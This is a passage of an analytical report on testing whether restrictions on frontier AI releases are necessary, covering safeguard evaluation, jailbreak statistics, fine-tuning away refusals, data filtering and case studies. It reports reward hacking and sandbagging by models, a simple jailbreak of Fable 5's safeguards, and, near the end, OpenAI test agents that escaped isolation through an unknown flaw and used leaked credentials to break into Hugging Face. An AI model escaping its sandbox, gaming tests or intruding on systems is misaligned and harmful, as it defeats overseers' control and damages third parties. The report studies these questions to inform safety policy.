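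One reply is to fix the baseline at a date, as Anthropic does when it measures biological uplift against the tools of 2023. This stops the baseline rising, but the comparison doesn't measure what a restriction would achieve now. Another is to set a limit on total harm as well as comparing the model with its rivals. This works until total harm exceeds the limit. After that, no restriction on a single model can bring harm back down to the limit, so under the strict definition no such restriction is necessary, however dangerous the situation has become. Only a rule that binds several developers could then be necessary.

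A more modest fix is to count only substitutes that are likely to last. Open weights can't be withdrawn once published, but a government can order a hosted model off the market, as happened to Mythos in June 2026, and its provider can strengthen the safeguards. If a developer publishes weights because a rival's hosted model is just as capable, a risk that could have been reversed becomes permanent.

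These clauses also depend heavily on what "comparable" means. A developer who wanted to invoke one could give a rival's model the faulty function and a hint, and would very likely find that model comparable.

### What can distort a score

A well-designed comparison can still mislead if a model's score doesn't reflect its ability. The most common reason is weak elicitation, where poor prompts, missing tools or too small a budget keep testers from drawing out what the model can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that better supporting software had at one point raised the average success rate on programming tasks by almost 40%.

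Token budgets matter just as much. In a study covered by The Decoder, Lyptus Research measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million. The study found that task length doubles every 5.7 months, so that increase equals about ten months of progress. It put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones, so a difference in token budgets could create or hide the entire gap.

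The same problem affects newer models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one.

Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores, because a model may remember a test's answers from its training data instead of working them out. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which is what contamination would produce. Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws partly for this reason, since no model can have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. But once a flaw is published, it can enter the training data of later models. The data for any model trained after April 2026 may include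 the FreeBSD flaw, so repeating AISLE's test on a new model would prove little.

Release looks safer than it is if testers underrate the restricted model, and the restriction looks more necessary than it is if they underrate the substitute. A developer usually knows its own model better than a rival's and has more reason to get the best performance from it, so its own comparison will tend to make its model look harder to replace. AISI says that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

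Models can also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of this than its predecessor. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse, which is called sandbagging. In its December 2025 report, AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so unprompted. Mowshowitz names sandbagging as a concern with Astra in practice, along with reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score instead of doing what the user wanted. In ExploitGym, Mythos captured the target file on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it got in through a different flaw from the one under test, which is why testers have to check for reward hacking.

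A model can't fake a working exploit even if it knows it is being tested, so success on a new, complete task is still strong evidence that it can do that task. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the model may have lacked tools, money or attempts, or may have held back. This makes it easier to show that a substitute for a model exists than that none does, and a developer who says that a model has no substitute needs to show how thoroughly it searched for one.

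## Tests of whether weaker measures would be enough

Even if a model is dangerous and has no substitute, withholding it may be unnecessary, because a weaker measure might keep harm within the limit. OpenAI relied on this reasoning in September 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra widely, judging that refusals, monitors and identity checks would be enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public five months earlier over similar abilities.

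### The alternatives to withholding a model

The table lists the main alternatives for a hosted model, roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | Cost to legitimate users | What a test has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Defences outside the model, such as patching software and screening orders for synthetic DNA | Almost none | How many attacks still succeed, whichever model the attacker used |
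| Monitoring and account bans | Some privacy, and occasional wrongful bans | How much an attacker gets done before detection |
| Refusals and filters | Wrongly blocked requests | How often harmful requests succeed and harmless ones fail |
| Rerouting sensitive requests to a weaker model or stricter settings | Worse answers on some topics | What the system fails to reroute, and what the fallback can do |
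| Identity-checked access to the most sensitive functions | Paperwork, delay, and exclusion of people who can't prove who they are | How often impostors get in and honest applicants don't |

The order is debatable. A filter that blocks a lot of ordinary biology may burden people more than an identity check on a few functions. Open weights with built-in safeguards don't fit into the order, because they give users more freedom than any hosted version, but the developer may have removed some knowledge for everyone.

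Defences outside the model work against every model, including open-weight ones, so evidence about them stays useful after a rival's release. DNA synthesis companies can check each order against known dangerous sequences, and an auditor can test this screening by placing orders the companies should refuse. For software, the main problem is slow patching. The median fix in the Zero Day Initiative's advisories took over three months, though some vendors, such as Google with Chrome, are much faster.

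Monitoring can work even if it misses most harmful requests. If it catches one in ten, an attacker who needs 50 requests has a 0.5% chance of finishing undetected on a single account. But an attacker who spreads the requests over 50 accounts loses only about five. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes harmful projects that users assemble from individually permissible steps across several accounts, and a realistic test of monitoring has to include such projects.

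Refusals and filters are easier to test because each request gives a result. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. In a test of the refusals alone, Astra resisted 91.5% of adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the comparison favors Astra. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on biology requests. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

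Rerouting depends on the same kind of detection. If the fallback is a model that is already public, rerouted requests add almost no risk, so the danger comes from the requests that the system fails to reroute. OpenAI does something similar for whole accounts by giving users it considers high-risk stricter settings, under which Astra refuses most cyber work that could be used for either attack or defence.

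### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and added further tiers in April. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's release of Mythos to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a newer model in May.

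Individuals who apply must pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes an approved account harder to steal. Anyone who doesn't comply goes back to standard access. Verified defenders can now use Astra with looser cyber safeguards through Daybreak Blue.

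OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and its intended use before allowing some research help that its filters would otherwise block. It still monitors users and blocks the most dangerous requests. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar tiered scheme for specialised biological software, with guidance on rating a tool's risk, judging whether users are legitimate and verifying their identity.

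To test an identity check, a red team (a group hired to attack a system) could apply with false credentials, try to take over approved accounts, and see how far an approved user can stray from the agreed purpose. The last test matters as much as the others because confirming who someone is doesn't show what they intend to do. The harm from relying on an identity check instead of withholding the model depends on both how many bad actors get in and what the looser safeguards then let them do.

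### Is the weaker measure worse by more than a stated margin?

Medical researchers face a similar question when a new treatment is gentler than the standard one. The new treatment doesn't have to be better, but it must not be worse by more than a margin stated in advance. A trial designed to show this is called a non-inferiority test. For a restriction r and a weaker measure r′, the test has to show that

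H(r′) − H(r) ≤ δ, where δ = h* − H(r)

The margin δ is the tolerated harm h* minus the harm that remains under the restriction. In the report's first worked example, the 90-day delay left a harm of 2 and the safeguards left a harm of 3, a difference of 1. At a tolerance of 2.5, δ is 0.5, so the safeguards fail because the difference is larger than δ. At a tolerance of 4, δ is 2 and they pass.

Real tests give a range of plausible values, so there are three possible results. With δ at 0.5, they might look like this:

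| 95% interval for the extra harm under the weaker measure | What follows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | The weaker measure is enough, so the restriction is unnecessary |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | The weaker measure isn't enough |
| 0.2 to 1.1 | Undecided |

Small tests usually give the result in the bottom row, which supports neither side. The four-arm trial that would have needed about 520 people per arm was a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points. If a restriction barely meets the limit, δ is close to zero, and no affordable trial could show that a weaker measure is good enough.

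Comparing two measures is easier than estimating total harm under each, because whatever the two situations share cancels out. But setting δ still requires an estimate of the harm that remains under the restriction, which isn't zero. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild three biological AI tools from published descriptions, given training resources and a limited budget. The agents came close to the released version of one tool and matched or exceeded published results for another, but had no clear success with the third. Withholding a tool's code therefore doesn't guarantee control over its capabilities. If enough people can rebuild the tool, harm may exceed the limit even under the restriction, which is then too weak to count as necessary.

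### What 300 blocked attempts can show

Suppose that testers make n independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If the true success rate per attempt is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if 300 attempts are all blocked, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million attempts, all blocked.

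The rule also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, but attacks on safeguards break this assumption in several ways. Many attempts are variations on one idea. If 300 attempts consist of ten methods in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a method succeed or fail together, there have been only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Attackers also learn from refusals, so the 301st attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first 300. And once someone finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, they can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

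Assuming independence can also understate the risk. OpenAI worries less about a single leaked answer in biology because an attacker would probably need repeated help over many steps. Suppose an attacker needs five answers and each gets through 17.1% of the time, the share that Astra didn't refuse in SecureBio's test. The chance of getting all five is about 1 in 7,000 if the results are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, but it's 17.1% if a jailbreak that works for one works for all.

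To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that adapt over a conversation. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is stricter than an average, because a model that gives no unsafe help in 99% of attempts would get through 100 independent attempts without a failure only 37% of the time.

Correlation between attempts matters less if each trial is a whole campaign by a separate team. Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Counting these campaigns as four trials gives an upper bound of 53% on the chance that a similar team would succeed. The teams could see more of the safeguards' decisions than an ordinary user can, so a real attacker would probably do worse with the same effort. But OpenAI's automated searches, which had even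 more inside information, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has put measures in place against them.

### Measuring effort instead of failure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long experts need to break a safeguard, a measure that makes more sense when attackers adapt. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may no longer be a good measure of the effort an attacker needs.

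A requirement for several hours of expert work would stop many opportunists but probably not an organised group. Whether that's enough depends on who does most of the harm, and in Commey's simulation the opportunists mattered a great deal.

A hosted model's provider can also repair a broken safeguard. If attackers find 12 serious jailbreaks a year and the provider fixes each one within three days, the model is exposed for about 36 days, or 10% of the year. If repairs take a month, it's exposed almost all the time. Repair speed can therefore matter as much as resistance to attack, but a test that ends before release can't measure it. Rerunning past incidents helps a little, though it covers only attacks that have already happened. For example, OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented a security incident involving the platform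 Hugging Face.

It is also easier to show that a weak measure fails than that it is good enough, which favours anyone defending a restriction. One good jailbreak can prove a safeguard inadequate, but 300 failed attempts only put a bound on the risk. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

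### Open weights after an attacker has retrained them

Safeguards on open weights have to work against an attacker who can change the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. They assumed the attacker had technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own methods, they trained the model further to stop refusing requests, then to do as well as possible on biology and cyber tasks.

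Retraining cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one internal test and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. On the cyber tests, it did no better than o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

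In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded from these results that an attacker could not raise the model to the company's "High" danger threshold. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests.

This was a good test of whether open release, the milder measure, would be enough, and withholding gpt-oss was probably unnecessary. Release was acceptable because the underlying model was below the capability threshold, not because of its safeguards, since the refusals disappeared in the test. The same test could not justify releasing a model like Astra, which OpenAI places above that threshold.

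Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have understated its full potential, because their training data was limited and their supporting software was simple.

### Removing knowledge before training

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, with no substantial effect on its biology scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried much heavier filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document containing several terms linked to hazardous biology, 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to put some harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

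The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology that stands in for weapons-relevant knowledge, and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best earlier methods could withstand. This is probably because the earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, mostly hide what a model knows, while a filtered model never learned it.

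But 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of what the models trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already has suitable data could reverse this safeguard for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that the data may be the real obstacle, since the public question sets and documents used in such research cost over $200,000 to make. They add that genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

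Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a protein's sequence. Relevant data may be easier to find for these models. They then measured the cost of restoring the lost performance, which rose with model size but reached only about $80 for the largest model. To check whether filtering harmed legitimate users, they used an equivalence test, a two-sided relative of the non-inferiority test. The change in prediction error on non-viral proteins was statistically equivalent to zero within ±0.02 units, so filtering did almost no damage there.

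*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is more optimistic and describes retraining a model to recover the removed knowledge as still quite expensive for an adversary. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by suppressing a subject during training. In a test on medical text with a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much data to restore normal performance as after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but if costs rose in proportion, 20 times $80 is still only $1,600.

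How much a safeguard helps depends on what the attacker's next-best route costs. If another open-weight model already has the knowledge, making this one more expensive to retrain protects nobody. If no such model exists, retraining has to cost more than the attackers of concern can pay, and $1,600 would stop very few groups capable of carrying out a biological attack. Filtering can reduce casual misuse, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it makes open release an adequate alternative to access limits for a model with very dangerous abilities.

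### Measures in combination

As Zhang notes, no single safeguard has proved sufficient, so developers use several at once. Their combined effect depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks. Suppose that refusals fail against 8.5% of adversarial prompts, as Astra's did in the cyber test, and that a monitor misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.85% of prompts get past both. The rate is 8.5% if every prompt that gets past the refusals also gets past the monitor, and zero if none does. Testing each safeguard separately can't show which case is true. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely, but only a test of the whole system can show whether this works.

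O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the few controlled tests of combined defences. Models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information that someone gave them. A second method, which disrupts how a trained model processes harmful topics, protected against this, but further training quickly undid it. Together, the two methods resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no model withstood attackers who also combined their methods, so testing combined defences against one attack at a time can make them seem more effective than they are.

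Some combinations of measures could make a restriction narrower without weakening it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small, removable part of a model. The developer could then give trusted users the complete model and everyone else a version without that part. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could let a filtered model search a specialist database only when serving a trusted user.

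### The work that safeguards block

A safeguard is a weaker measure only if it leaves legitimate users better off than withholding the model would. In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguards blocked 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the rates in that test, if 100 of a million biology requests were harmful, Astra's safeguards would block 83 of those and about 47,000 harmless requests.

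In cybersecurity, standard safeguards weigh heavily on defenders, who often have to build a working exploit, as an attacker would, to find out whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's evaluation, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate for authorised simulated attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. For defenders without verified access, the standard safeguards are nearly as restrictive on these tasks as having no model, so the identity check may be the less restrictive measure for anyone who can pass it.

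Under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, which suggests that the looser safeguards are fairly specific. But OpenAI chose the task sets behind the figures, and the figures don't measure how many defenders apply, wait or give up.

### Can anyone test every alternative?

One objection is that nobody can prove a restriction is necessary, because the list of alternatives never ends. The five hosted measures in the table can be combined in 31 ways, even without counting different settings, and someone may always think of another measure.

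The definition makes the problem smaller because it counts only feasible measures. If adding a safeguard never increases harm, the full set of milder measures is at least as protective as any selection from it, so a developer can start by testing all of them together at their strictest settings. If harm still exceeds the limit, every smaller combination fails too, and one test replaces 31. If the full set keeps harm within the limit and is less restrictive than withholding the model, withholding is unnecessary, and the developer can run further tests to find which measures are safe to drop.

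The shortcut fails when a safeguard hinders defenders. A filter that stops them from checking flaws may raise total harm, so the strictest combination isn't always the safest. In that case, testers should also try the full set of safeguards with verified defenders exempt from the filter.

The objection is still right that necessity is relative to the measures someone has examined. A developer can reasonably claim that a restriction was necessary given a named set of alternatives, tested at stated settings on a certain date. New measures can change that conclusion. A developer who rejected open weights in October 2026 because filtering was too easy to undo would have had reason to test again in November, when Glarou and Jaggi published their method.

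## Evidence from actual staged releases and withdrawals

Real launches involve real attackers and defenders, unlike trials and red-team exercises. But each launch happens either with a given restriction or without it, so any claim about what the restriction achieved relies on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

### GPT-2's quiet nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version immediately, a medium one in May and larger ones in August and November, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* puts the gap between the announcement and the release of the full weights at 264 days.

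OpenAI used the time between stages to monitor public forums for misuse, and found people discussing it but no direct misuse. Outside partners studied the risks, and one group showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. When it published the full weights in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

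That result is consistent with both a restriction that worked and one that nobody needed. Suppose nine quiet months were 95% likely if OpenAI was holding back a real danger and 99% likely if there was no danger. Someone who began with even odds should then be only 51% confident that there was no danger.

The months after November 2019, when anyone could download the full GPT-2 model, are more informative. If the restriction had been preventing serious harm, harm should have risen then, but no major misuse became public. This is moderate evidence that withholding the largest version was unnecessary, although machine-written spam is hard to recognise and the delay may have given others time to prepare. The last stage probably achieved little, since the two students who replicated GPT-2 had already published their version of the full model in August.

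OpenAI's overcautious forecast about GPT-2 is a reason to check Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, but it is weak evidence for critics' suggestion that those warnings were marketing too. Mythos is much more capable, and Anthropic had counts of working exploits, whereas OpenAI's fears in 2019 were mostly about what people might do with fluent text.

### Glasswing found flaws faster than people could fix them

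Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 and gave defenders access first, for a period with no fixed end. Anthropic planned to release models of this class once it had strong enough safeguards. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

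The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the browser maker Mozilla. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search, but the earlier one should have left fewer easy flaws to find. This is good evidence that Mythos helped at least one defender, and therefore that the early-access window was useful.

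Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest ones.

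Judging the window requires knowing how many flaws defenders had fixed before attackers could get a comparable model. Anthropic's public dashboard provides some of this data for open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures, *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported the August figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest in November.

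| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Late August | 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The right row depends on which model counts as comparable. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. The last count before then was 97 patches, so anyone who got past Fable's safeguards in June would have found most of the reported flaws still open. If the comparable model has to be open-weight, there was more time to patch. By late October, GLM-5.3 could build Firefox exploits from published fixes, and the count a few days later was 629 patches.

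These figures leave out most of what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, because no total is public. They also don't show whether users installed the patches.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has checked Anthropic's claims against its ledger, a separate public list of individual findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421. By November the ledger showed 217 and the dashboard 629, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's published definitions don't explain a gap that large. Even the 629 fixes on the dashboard cover only an eighth of the reported flaws.

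The ledger's duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. Garrity therefore seems mistaken in taking the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of rediscovery.

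Claude's severity ratings should also be discounted. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3% that. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and the six confirmed vulnerabilities were of low severity.

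### Would a longer window have helped?

Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 flaws, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

The unpatched flaws are a reason to keep Mythos-class models away from attackers. Opponents of restriction are also right that extra time produces few patches when there are too few people to check and repair code. Under the formula for a defender-first window, success is unlikely at any feasible length if patches are deployed slowly. A developer could do more by concentrating on the flaws that attackers would value most, or by paying for maintainers' time.

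A milder measure also seemed to work well for some defenders. Anthropic reported that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. As Anthropic pointed out, those companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. The comparison therefore reflects who does the repairs more than which model is better, but it suggests that exclusive access to the best model isn't always what defenders lack.

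Attackers have made little known use of the flaws. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly registered vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. Defenders may have patched the dangerous ones in time, the flaws may never have been attractive to attackers, or it may be too early to tell. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had exploited 1.3% of the 1,061 flaws traced to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

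Anthropic's own statements show how quickly a claim that access limits are necessary can become outdated. On 22 May, it said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a Mythos-class model, which amounts to claiming that no weaker measure would do. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, having doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch. If its judgement was right on both dates, the restriction stopped being necessary at some point between them. Its length therefore depended partly on when Anthropic chose to hire and reassign people, and an earlier effort might have ended it sooner.

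### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The reported trigger was a finding by Amazon researchers, which reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular code base and fix its flaws.

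Anthropic replied that people could get the same results from other models. It reported that, in its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

The government's reasons are less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that officials rejected this argument and held that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Freifeld and Shepardson, covering the order for Reuters, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a different risk in a letter to Anthropic, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. We Got This Covered, relaying a report by Politico, quotes an unnamed official who said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

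In another account, officials feared that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this account rests on a single source. Anthropic told reporters that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. The two sides also disagree about how the talks went. An official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

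The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 after determining that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

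### How the public evidence fits a necessity claim

A claim that the order was necessary contains the same four parts as any other.

| Part of the claim | Public evidence for it | Public evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the models available would have caused intolerable harm | Amazon's bypass, and an unnamed official's statement that it was verified | No published report, estimate of harm or stated tolerance |
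| The order would bring harm within the limit | Both models went offline completely | Weaker models that reproduced the findings stayed on sale |
| No weaker measure would have done so | None | A better classifier met the government's concerns within 18 days |
| The order covered no more, and lasted no longer, than it had to | Trusted organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks | Every Fable user lost access, including US citizens |

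Anthropic's tests are the most specific evidence about harm, but Anthropic was defending its own product, and the tests covered only the flaws described in Amazon's report. AISLE's experiments with known flaws showed that weaker models can look equal to a stronger one on simple cases and still do worse on hard ones. The officials could have been right if the same bypass worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model could do. Anthropic said that the bypass exposed no such ability. It also said that researchers at the government's own CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A public test of the bypass on difficult, unseen code would have settled much of the argument.

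The new classifier didn't exist on 12 June, so it doesn't prove that a less restrictive measure was available then. But Fable already rerouted sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic had said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic could perhaps have rerouted every request involving software security until the new classifier was ready, leaving Fable available for everything else. If this would have worked, the order was unnecessary even if the bypass was dangerous. Neither side has published a comparison of the order with this option.

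The bypass that triggered the order doesn't easily explain the order's scope. A bypass of Fable's safeguards matters because it might give a member of the public abilities like those of Mythos 5. The vetted organisations using Mythos 5 already had those abilities with Anthropic's permission, so the bypass was no reason to cut them off. Fear of foreign military intelligence might be a reason, but a classifier that blocks one technique would do little to address that fear. Fortune reported that Lutnick publicly explained the end of the controls by saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but that explanation doesn't make clear what had changed.

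Hoefer distinguishes two theories that the government might have been applying. On an incremental-risk theory, officials would restrict a model only if its marginal risk was high, so Anthropic's tests would be highly relevant. On a capability-based theory, they would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, regardless of what other models on the market can do. Hoefer makes a serious argument for the capability-based view. Nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This supports acting before all the evidence is in, but it doesn't show that a complete shutdown is necessary, and the provider of a hosted model can still withdraw access later.

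On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced a limited launch of GPT-5.6. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, the company delayed the full launch at the government's request and first gave access to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a process for future releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

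There is even less public information about the GPT-5.6 limit than about the one on Fable. Neither OpenAI nor the government named a test result or an incident that made the limit necessary. The delay gave officials time to examine the model, so it may have helped. But OpenAI had shown them the model's capabilities before the launch, and nobody has explained why further testing required withholding the model from other customers.

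### An intrusion by models the public couldn't use

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were part of an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have so that the test would show the models' full ability.

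The test was supposed to run in isolation. From 8 July, the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test. They used login credentials that other people had left exposed online to get into its systems, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The compromise lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

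Limits on public access could not have prevented this, because the public had no access to the main model. Under the definition of necessity, the harm that remains under a restriction includes any harm the model causes inside the company. A developer who assumes this internal harm is zero will overestimate what withholding achieves, and may call a restriction sufficient when total harm is still above the limit. Withholding a model can also prolong the internal risk if the company keeps using it with weaker controls than it would apply to customers.

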